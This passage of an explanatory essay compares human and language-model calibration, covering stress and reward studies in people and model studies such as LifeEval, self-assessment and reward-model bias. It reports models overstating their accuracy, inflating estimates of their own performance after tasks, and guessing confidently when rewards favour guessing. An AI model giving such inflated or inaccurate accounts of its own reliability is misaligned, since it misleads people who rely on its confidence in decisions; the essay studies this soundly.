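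In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) stressed people directly. For twelve minutes, 27 volunteers alternated between holding a hand in ice water and doing mental arithmetic while an assessor told them to go faster. Before and after, they took a memory test in which they said whether they had seen a picture before and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Their average meta-d′/d′ was 0.63 before the stress and 0.65 after it, but the comparison is too uncertain to rule out a considerable change in either direction. Discrimination after the stress was poorer mainly among volunteers who rated the procedure more unpleasant, not those who rated it more painful or stressful. But nobody took the two tests without the ice water in between, and the volunteers took the first test at home and the second in a hospital research centre.

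Smith and colleagues also tested whether severe stress in the past has a lasting effect. They gave a similar memory test online to 36 people with intrusive memories of a stressful or traumatic event and to 44 people with no history of mental illness. There was no clear difference in the ratio, which was 0.80 in the first group and 0.83 in the second. For ethical reasons they had removed the most disturbing pictures, so they didn't test how people with intrusive memories judge themselves when something upsets them again.

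Experiments on noradrenaline, another chemical the body releases under stress, contradict each other. In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance* (2017), Hauser, Allen and colleagues gave 20 people 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks some of noradrenaline's effects, and 20 others a placebo. Both groups judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The propranolol group had a higher AUROC, mostly because they were less confident when they were wrong. The improvement was 1.26 standard deviations, a large effect.

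The benefit did not replicate when Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, gave the same dose to 30 people, who were each tested on propranolol and on placebo on different days. The drug seemed to make discrimination worse. Their statistical model gives an 81% probability of a decrease, which is weak evidence of harm and no support for the earlier benefit. Both results could be right, since the second study used a different task and ran it at the end of a long session, but more probably the first estimate was inflated by its small sample.

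| | People compared | Accuracy | Average confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes and colleagues, cortisol response | 27 | No difference | No difference | Weaker in strong responders |
| Reyes and colleagues, hydrocortisone | 46 | Briefly better | No difference | Weaker in three blocks of five |
| Smith and colleagues, ice water | 27 | No change | No change | No overall change |
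| Hauser and colleagues, propranolol | 40 | No difference | No difference | Better |
| Ershadmanesh and colleagues, propranolol | 30 | No difference | No difference | Probably worse |

In all of these studies except the one with ice water, the accuracy column can't show whether people got worse at the task, because software matched the difficulty to each person's ability. This kept changes in accuracy from distorting the measure of discrimination, but it also meant that anyone who started to see less well would have got easier images instead of making more errors. The images didn't need to get easier, so the stress or the drugs apparently didn't affect people's eyesight. But the greatest danger in a crisis is that people get worse without noticing, and an experiment that holds accuracy steady can't test for that.

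Average confidence differs between more and less anxious people. In *Interoception of breathing and its relationship with anxiety* (2021), people tried to detect a slight resistance to their breathing. Those with moderate anxiety rated their confidence at 6.2 on average, against 6.7 for those with low anxiety, and discriminated about equally well. The moderately anxious group also needed a stronger resistance to notice it, so some of their lower confidence may have been justified. The study measured anxiety as a personality trait, though, and a normally calm person who panics may behave quite differently.

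### Deadlines

In the experiment closest to a real emergency, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, tested 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students in a mock hospital room with a computerised dummy and a monitor showing vital signs such as blood pressure and heart rate. The 25 cases came from real emergency admissions. For each case, participants judged whether the patient was at risk of dying, needing resuscitation or going into intensive or high-dependency care, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had 20 seconds for each of the first twelve cases and no time limit for the rest.

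The deadline had no detectable effect on overall accuracy or average confidence, and the graphs of confidence against accuracy looked much the same with and without it. But time pressure did seem to make nurses more confident on easy cases, where they were underconfident, and less confident on hard ones, where they were overconfident. Both changes moved their confidence toward their accuracy.

These results don't establish that deadlines improve calibration. The timed cases always came first and were different from the untimed ones, so practice, tiredness or the cases themselves could have caused the difference. Twenty seconds also may not have felt like much pressure, since Yang and colleagues cite research finding that critical care nurses make a judgment or decision about every 30 seconds throughout a shift. They also cite earlier studies in which people became less confident when they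 had less time. A calibrated person should become less confident if haste makes her less accurate, but the nurses' accuracy didn't fall.

Experience affected confidence more than the deadline did. The experienced nurses, who had worked for twelve years on average, were 80% confident and right 73.5% of the time, while the students were 73% confident and right 73.7% of the time. Experience had apparently raised the nurses' confidence without improving their accuracy, at least on this task. Discrimination was the same in both groups.

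Some of the overconfidence on hard cases comes from how the researchers defined "hard". They called a case hard if a standard early-warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, pointed to the wrong answer. A nurse who read the vital signs correctly would therefore tend to get these cases wrong.

### Rewards and losses

People might be overconfident in experiments simply because nothing depends on their answers. If so, raising the stakes should help. Mostly it doesn't.

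In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of stakes on confidence by revealing the stakes only after people had answered. They asked 32 people which of two patches had the higher contrast. After each choice, a coloured frame showed whether the person could win points for being right, lose points for being wrong, or neither, and the person then rated their confidence. Confidence was about 1.6 percentage points higher when people could win than when they could lose, but discrimination didn't change.

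The same bias appears when people learn by trial and error. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (2019), participants learned equally well whether they were seeking gains or avoiding losses, but were less confident when avoiding losses. This remained true in an experiment that rewarded people for reporting their confidence honestly.

Paying people for accurate confidence can make them overconfident. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, had 128 people memorise 60 words and predict, after seeing each one, how likely they were to recall it. Everyone earned money for the words they recalled, and half could also win or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction. Those with money at stake on their predictions overestimated their recall by 14 points on average, while the others were almost exactly right. In a repeat with 129 people,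 the figures were 9 points and 1 point. Recall hardly differed between the groups. Discrimination, meaning how well predictions distinguished words people later recalled from those they didn't, improved in the first experiment, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant in the second.

There is a catch in the payment scheme. Someone who thinks she has probability p of recalling a word, and states q, can expect to earn

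5 × (2q − 1) × (2p − 1) cents.

She earns most by stating 100% if p is above 50%, and 0% if it is below. The formula therefore rewards exaggeration, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. Bröder and colleagues accept this, and chose it because participants find proper rules hard to understand. But exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain the result. In the first experiment, people without the extra payment predicted an average recall of only 38%, so exaggeration should mostly have lowered predictions. Instead, the average prediction was higher with the payment, at 50%. Bröder and colleagues suspect that the prospect of winning money puts people in a good mood, which makes them optimistic.

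They also review earlier experiments, most of which found that rewards increased overconfidence. In one, people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer, and the ranges contained it much less often when people were paid for accuracy. Payment reduced overconfidence in two studies of real exams, but only because the students got better marks, not because they became less sure of themselves. Even very large sums don't seem to improve people's reasoning much. Researchers offered people in Kenya roughly a month's income for solving problems that test common reasoning errors, and the participants spent longer on the problems but were only slightly more accurate.

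Paying people to be accurate doesn't eliminate overplacement either. In *Overconfidence is universal?* (2018), researchers in Canada, Hong Kong and Japan paid people to guess accurately how they would rank on an empathy test. Before taking it, all four groups overrated themselves by 9 to 14 percentage points. After taking it, three of the four lowered their estimates, so trying the task helped them more than the prospect of payment had.

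Most crises threaten losses, so if these results carry over, danger should make people a little less confident. That would help an overconfident adviser only slightly. Even a loss effect ten times the one Hoven and colleagues found would close only about half of the 33-point gap between confidence and accuracy in the 90% answers of Friedman's security officials. Leaders also don't always see a crisis as a threat, and those planning a rescue or an invasion may be thinking mainly about what they could gain.

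### From ice water to a national emergency

The stress in these experiments may have been too mild, because ethics committees don't let researchers frighten people the way a war or an epidemic does. This objection applies less to the hydrocortisone experiment, whose dose had a realistic effect on cortisol. Duration is a bigger problem. The pill's effect on discrimination faded about an hour after the men took it, and none of the experiments kept anyone awake for two nights, whereas a national emergency can last for weeks.

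The tasks are also very different from the decisions a government makes. A person judging hundreds of flashing patches bases her confidence on how well she saw each one, whereas a minister deciding whether to close the borders relies on memory, argument and other people's reports. It isn't clear that results carry over even from one laboratory task to another, since hydrocortisone weakened discrimination in a visual task while ice water had no overall effect in a memory task.

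Two other studies suggest that ordinary laboratory stress may not change decisions much. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* (2022) had people give a speech to expressionless judges and count down from 1,022 in thirteens, and found no change in how they dealt with unknown odds. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* (2021) likewise found no effect on several kinds of economic choice. Neither was a study of confidence, and the results could mean either that people's judgment holds up under stress or that laboratory stress is too unlike a real emergency to affect it.

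The best reason to expect better calibration in real emergencies is that the people who handle them are trained and work in teams, whereas most volunteers in these experiments were untrained and worked alone. Training and teamwork reduced overconfidence among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, but nobody knows how much they would help under acute stress, which those volunteers didn't face. Training that lets people perform well under pressure may not help them judge how well they are performing, and long experience made Yang's nurses more confident but no more accurate.

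Whether teams protect judgment depends on the kind of error that stress causes. Averaging the views of four people halves the error if stress adds random noise to each person's confidence, but doesn't reduce the error if the same frightening reports push all four in the same direction. People who face the same deadline in the same room seem especially likely to make the same errors.

Settling this question would require records of real emergencies that include people's confidence at the time as well as their decisions. Research on fire commanders and on emergency care outside hospitals contains very few such records. A pilot who lands during a simulated engine fire shows skill, but researchers can't assess her calibration unless someone asks her beforehand how likely she is to succeed.

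### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

The CIA wanted to land a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba to help overthrow Fidel Castro. In February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, assessed the plan for President Kennedy and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of ultimate success. David Gray, the general in charge of the assessment, later said that this meant about 30%, according to Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion. Kennedy seems to have read the assessment as encouragement. In April, about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

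One failure can't show that the Chiefs were overconfident. A plan with a 30% chance of success fails 70% of the time, and a plan with a 5% chance fails 95% of the time. Defeat was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely (0.95/0.70) if the true chance was 5% as if it was 30%, which is hardly any evidence of overconfidence. If the Chiefs had given ten independent plans a 30% chance each and all ten had failed, the ratio would have been about 21.

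The Chiefs had assessed a plan to land near the town of Trinidad. Kennedy later moved the landing to a different part of the coast and cut back the air strikes, so their assessment didn't apply to the invasion that took place. They also wrote it ten weeks before the landing, so they weren't under the pressure of an emergency.

The report misled Kennedy by describing Gray's 30% estimate as a "fair chance" instead of giving the number, and it would have done so even if the estimate had been perfectly calibrated. The number might not have stopped him from approving the invasion, because he also had the CIA's assurances and would have had to disband an exile force training in Guatemala if he cancelled.

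## How well calibrated are language models, and do they err as people do?

The Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy a phrase when a number would have been more useful. A language model will give a number for almost anything when asked, but it is hard to know how far to trust that number. In the main comparisons so far, models were overconfident on average and about as well calibrated as ordinary people. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions. But models and people often make mistakes on different questions. After finishing a task, people also tend to become less confident in how they did, while most models tend to become more confident.

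### Eleven models, six tests

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. They tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They also tested six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, which answer more directly. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the option with the highest probability counted as its answer.

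The overall gap of nine points, 88% confidence against 79% accuracy, hides large differences between the six tests. These are averages over the eleven models:

| Test | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 84% | 59% | 25 points |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
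| Predicting lifespans | 61% | 53% | 7 points |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| Reading passages from a college entrance exam | 82% | 94% | −12 points |

Weighting these figures by the number of questions gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, lower than the published averages but still nine points apart.

Hardly any individual model is close to the figure for logic puzzles. Four of the eleven solved at least 95% of the puzzles. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, and their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 90% confidence but solved 38%, while o3 averaged 82% confidence and solved 97%. The figure also covers only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the analysis kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

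### Guessing when someone will die

Logic puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, so a comparison between them can't isolate what difficulty does to confidence. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which keeps the question the same and changes only how hard it is:

1. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25.
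2. It guesses how old he will be when he dies.
3. It states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
4. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables and compare the two.

The calculation adds up the chance of death at every age within the margin:

chance = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i, given the age already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose a woman has reached 90, the model predicts that she will die at 91, and the margin is one year. The prediction is right if she dies at 90, 91 or 92. If the chance of death were 20% at each of those ages, the chance that the prediction is right would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 49%. A model with a stated confidence of 70% would be 21 points overconfident on that question. Most calibration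 tests need many answers to measure calibration, because each answer is either right or wrong.

At the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. At the twenty-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the true chance, but only a little over half as much.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Better guesses of age don't explain the difference, because both groups guessed almost as well as possible. The reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right and the chat models' guesses 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time.

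Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A model scores near 0 if its confidence closely follows difficulty and about 1 if its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996; its confidence averaged 80%, while its chance of being right averaged 53%.

Reasoning may not have caused the difference, since the two groups also differ in size, age and maker. Some models may also have memorised the life tables. An automated check by Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the eleven models, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. But the two Claude reasoning models showed almost no strong signs of memorisation and were still well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06. Excluding every answer with any sign of memorisation gave group averages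 of 0.044 and 0.133, but left three of the reasoning models with fewer than fifty answers each.

LifeEval is good evidence that some models can give accurate odds when reliable statistics exist, but such statistics are often missing in a crisis. Even if a model's training data contains no life tables, it contains a great deal about how long people live. Nobody has comparable statistics in the first week of a new disease.

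### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all eleven. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on trivia. Sonnet got 92% right with an ECE of 0.048, and DeepSeek 91% with an ECE of 0.029.

These good results don't establish that calibration has improved. Given the hard-easy effect, a model that gets nine questions in ten right should show little overconfidence, and the older models were slightly underconfident on science questions, where they got 96% right. A fair test of progress would use questions that the new models often get wrong. Such questions are getting harder to write, and the two models together made only 17 errors on 99 trivia questions.

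Calibration also depended on how confidence was requested. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it gave its confidence along with its answer. When it was asked in a second request for the probability that the same answer was true, its average confidence fell to 78%, which made it 13 points underconfident.

Mistakes in the answer key also start to matter when models are this accurate. One key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so it marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. Correcting such mistakes raised DeepSeek's accuracy by four points and Sonnet's by three. Marking a confident correct answer as wrong makes a model look overconfident, so errors in the key may account for part of the nine-point gap that Michael and colleagues found.

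Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write five claims about each of twenty people and attach a confidence to each claim. Average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five it contradicted. Five contradicted claims are too few for a firm estimate, but a reader could easily miss a nine-point difference.

### People and models on the same questions

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked both online workers and free versions of popular chatbots to predict American football games and Oscar winners, guess what sketches depicted, and answer two sets of trivia questions. The second set was about a private university and used unpublished data, so nobody could look up the answers.

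In 24 comparisons of calibration, the chatbots did better than people 13 times, equally well 4 times and worse 7 times. In 28 comparisons of discrimination, they did better 10 times, equally well 14 times and worse 4 times. Discrimination was often very poor for both people and chatbots. On the first trivia set, people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the best chatbot, Claude Sonnet 3.5, reached 0.65.

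The calibration tally favors the chatbots more than is apparent, because it ignores whether they overestimate or underestimate their scores. Cash and colleagues took the absolute difference between how many answers each participant expected to get right and how many they did get right, then averaged it over participants. On the first trivia set, people expected 11.2 correct answers out of 22 on average and got 11.5, but individuals were off by an average of 3.5 questions, some too high and some too low. GPT-4o predicted 17.1 and got 13.8, with an average error of 3.4, so the tally records a tie. But averaging the people's estimates could have canceled most of their error, whereas GPT-4o overestimated by much the same amount each of the hundred times it was asked.

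People and chatbots also weren't always overconfident on the same items. On the sketches, the words that made people overconfident made ChatGPT overconfident too, with a correlation of 0.91. But on the first trivia set, the correlations between people's overconfidence and each chatbot's were close to zero. Most pairs of chatbots were much more alike, with correlations of up to 0.83. A person may therefore be a better check on a chatbot than another chatbot would be.

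The people in the studies above weren't experts, but *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) tested experienced quiz players, who did better than the models. A moderator read out clues that got steadily easier, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer. An early answer won points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, so players had to judge when they knew enough. Seventeen human teams played against one another and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model.

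The models interrupted questions with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. GPT-4 was especially overconfident near the start of a question, when it had few clues. People in a crisis also most need good advice early on, when they have little information. Most of the human teams knew less than the best models but had a better ratio of right to wrong interruptions. One player remarked that the models "obviously knew a lot" but judged their own knowledge badly. Skill varied widely among the human teams, so the result could have been different if the models had played other teams.

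The contest put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the question writers could see the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5, and rewrote their clues so that it would fail until nearly the end of each question. They could also keep clues that drew confident wrong answers from it. Second, the models didn't decide when to interrupt. The researchers set a confidence threshold for each one using older, easier questions, so some of the premature interruptions may reflect a badly chosen threshold.

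*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that both neuroscientists and models were right more often when they were more confident. This is evidence of discrimination, though the article calls it calibration. The study measured the models' confidence by how much more probability they assigned to one abstract than to another, so it can't show whether their stated confidence would have been as useful.

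### Surer after answering

Cash and colleagues asked for an estimate before three of their tasks and again afterwards, without telling anyone how they had done. These are the average numbers of correct answers:

| Task | Who | Expected before | Estimated after | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| | Gemini | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
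| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| | Gemini | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.7 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| | Gemini | 17.8 | 20.2 | 16.7 |

People lowered their estimates every time. This made the estimates more accurate for the sketches and the university questions, but on the first trivia set it left people expecting to do worse than chance. ChatGPT and Gemini raised theirs, sometimes only slightly. Gemini recognised about one sketch in twenty but afterwards estimated that it had recognised fourteen. Claude Sonnet's estimates also rose, but Claude Haiku's fell.

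Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found something similar by separating confidence estimates from answering. They gave three models sets of ten questions. In one version, the model answered all ten and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it answered none and estimated how many it could get right. On expert-level chemistry, skipping the answers cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.31 to 0.16 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.22. On college biology, where Claude got about 90% right, the same change raised its ECE from 0.08 to 0.17. Like Friedman's two-minute lesson for security officials, the method seems to work partly by lowering confidence across the board, and it has the same drawback of worsening calibration when confidence wasn't too high to begin with.

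The cleanest test held the answer fixed and varied who appeared to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a large set of multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways.

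| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | Same, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

ECE was also higher for "own" answers, by 0.10 to 0.26 on average in the open models. Since only one option can be right, confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. It added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the answers came from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared to come from the model. The excess was smaller among Friedman's officials, whose paired answers added up to 110%.

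The researchers put each option into the model's reply, including the three wrong ones, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. When a model is usually right, the fact that it gave an answer is some evidence that the answer is correct, but here that evidence was false. Still, the gap also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest pasting the model's answer into a new message as if the user had written it, and only then asking for a confidence rating.

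This effect may have inflated one result in the study by Michael and colleagues. They asked models to judge supplied answers but told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96% on that test, although only 52% of the answers were true.

### Do similar errors have similar causes?

Michael and colleagues think the hard-easy effect arises in models, as it may in people, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. LifeEval makes a simple version of this hard to believe. Noise can create overconfidence when people pick whichever answer seems likeliest from their noisy estimates, but in LifeEval a model guesses an age and then rates the guess. Errors that are as often high as low would mostly cancel out. Some overconfidence would remain because stated probabilities can't go below zero, but that limit would raise an average from 9.6% to 34.2% only if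 the errors were typically 70 points or more, whereas rewording the request moved the newer models' confidence by only 4 to 8 points.

A habit of staying near a usual confidence level fits the results better, especially for a model like Claude Haiku 3. Like Ana, the doctor who said 70% every time, Haiku could have been calibrated by always stating its average success rate, but its average confidence was 27 points above that rate.

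Models might have picked up such a habit from human writing. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five, compared with about a fifth of all whole percentages. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the "experts" were more confident but about equally accurate. Models were also less confident when playing a woman than when playing other genders, again with similar accuracy. Their confidence followed stereotypes while their accuracy barely changed, which suggests imitation.

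But models don't just repeat a familiar number. Meyer and colleagues asked them for the chance of being wrong instead of the chance of being right, and after converting the answers back, found that confidence had moved by only 4 to 7 points on average. If the models had been repeating a familiar number, they would have given the same high figures for both questions.

Models also seem to judge how hard a question is in general better than they judge their own ability to answer it. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked twenty models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each question before they tried. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. If models could judge their own abilities, then when one said yes and another said no, the one that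 said yes should have done better. It did only slightly better, and the advantage disappeared after Moran and Whiting allowed for one model being better overall. A Claude model's confidence predicted a Gemini model's performance about as well as it predicted the Claude model's own.

People rely on general difficulty too, but they can also notice when a name won't come to mind or a calculation felt shaky. Cash and colleagues suspect that models lack this kind of evidence, which would explain why most of them learned so little from doing the task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests that models may instead register uncertainty but fail to communicate it. Moran and Whiting's results give this some support, since on three of six tests a simple statistical formula applied to the text of a model's reasoning predicted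 success better than the model's own yes-or-no judgment.

Of the explanations for miscalibration in people, motivated reasoning applies least well to models. People may overrate themselves because it feels good or impresses others, and a model might behave as if it had such a motive if post-training rewarded confident answers. But that motive poorly explains a model like o3, which got 98% of the reading questions right and was only 76% confident. The hard-easy effect in models also doesn't rule out motives in people, because different causes can produce the same curve.

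The extra confidence in "own" answers is the result that most resembles vanity. To test whether it is, researchers could tell a model that an answer came from another copy of the same model. The extra confidence should remain the same if the model is drawing a sensible inference from its own record, and disappear if it is favouring itself.

Averaging many estimates, each from a differently worded request, should remove most of a model's overconfidence if noise causes it, but leave it in place if the cause is imitation of human writers. Researchers could test imitation directly by training two otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how confident the human writers sound, then checking whether the models differ in confidence but not in accuracy. An emergency team could run the averaging test on its own model before a crisis, using old cases with known outcomes, to learn whether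 asking several times is worth the extra time.

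## What does post-training do to a model's calibration?

Post-training usually makes a model's token probabilities less well calibrated. Its effect on stated confidence is harder to summarize, because stated confidence is poorly calibrated before post-training too. Developers can correct much of the miscalibration by rewarding a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. In small models this has cut calibration error by half or more with almost no loss of accuracy, but the models' confidence still falls too little when the questions get harder.

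### Why next-word training calibrates token probabilities

In pre-training, the penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or about 0.76. If it gives them 70% and 30%, its average penalty is about 0.61, the lowest possible. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a model minimizes its average penalty by matching the real frequencies.

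Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. Suppose a model gave slightly too much probability to all the texts it rated as likely. Scaling those probabilities down together would lower its average penalty in training. Training keeps adjusting the model to lower this penalty, so a well-trained model shouldn't have such a simple error left. But the argument only rules out a crude overall error and doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

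A pretrained model's calibration also measures how well it predicts text, not whether the text is true. If most writers repeat a myth, a model that expects the myth is well calibrated. Even flawless training text wouldn't prevent mistakes. A model can easily learn that a date follows the words "was born on", but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. So developers have good reason to train the model further.

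### Before and after

The early evidence that post-training damages calibration is now mostly of historical interest. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) both found that pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities and that models trained on human preferences were overconfident. The GPT-4 report compared the same model on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Tian and colleagues (2023) then found a partial workaround. In models trained on human preferences, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, so users could get a better estimate by asking the model how confident it was.

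Post-training also damages the calibration of token probabilities in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. Post-training, together with the chat format that assistants use, raised accuracy by about 5 points and ECE by about 16 points on average. ECE rose in all six models, but unevenly. It went from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model. The chat format accounted for only about 3 of the 16 points.

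Too much fine-tuning on example answers may contribute to poor calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues found that calibration was best early in fine-tuning and then got worse, while accuracy improved only slightly.

Tian's advice to ask the model doesn't always work. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the post-trained models for a percentage, ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71, much worse than for the token probabilities. They asked about the wrong options as well as the right one, so a model that tends to agree with any option it is given would do very badly. The comparison with Tian is therefore unfair, but the result does show that whether the advice works depends on how one asks.

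The pretrained versions' stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. That fits the idea that models imitate the confidence of human writers, since next-word training doesn't check the stated confidence against whether the answer is correct. So when an assistant says it's 95% sure and is wrong, post-training may have worsened a problem that already existed in the pretrained model.

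### Reward models like high numbers

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. Developers then use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The language model learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct, the language model will learn to sound confident.

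Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from a standard test for reward models and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models scored the same answer higher when it had a high rating, whether people had preferred or rejected that answer.

The experiment is neat, but I wouldn't draw strong psychological conclusions from it, because the reward model might be responding to the 9 in "Confidence: 9" as if it were a grade.

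The same bias showed up in finished models. On a set of common-sense questions, two models' confidence ratings were widely spread before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. Yet their calibration didn't reliably get worse. Preference training raised ECE in fewer than half of 24 comparisons across six sets of questions, partly because it often raised accuracy too. The bias did more harm when the training prompts included a request for a confidence rating. Adding such prompts raised ECE in nine of twelve comparisons for the Llama model, although the results for a Mistral model were mixed.

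Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with the confidence rating removed, and s is the stated confidence. If the stated confidence is 90%, an answer that scores one point above the recent average earns an extra 0.8, and an answer that scores one point below it loses 0.8. On the common-sense questions, this cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05.

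But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the model's confidence had fallen overall without becoming any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the reward is linear in s, the formula also rewards exaggeration, as Bröder and colleagues' payments for memory predictions did.

### Why guessing pays

Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use the same rule. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three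 different wrong dates.

This explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they overstate their confidence. If only correctness is rewarded, a model could guess and add that it was only 5% sure without changing its reward, so its stated confidence can drift during training.

Kalai and colleagues would fix the exams. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

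p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a mistake costs nine points. The mayor's threshold for evacuating the town follows from the same arithmetic.

### A reward that peaks at the true probability

An exam with one threshold only shows whether a model's confidence is above or below it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a probability q with each answer, and subtract the squared error of that probability from the reward for correctness:

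reward = c − (q − c)²

As before, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The part in square brackets is the expected Brier penalty, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Substituting this gives

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

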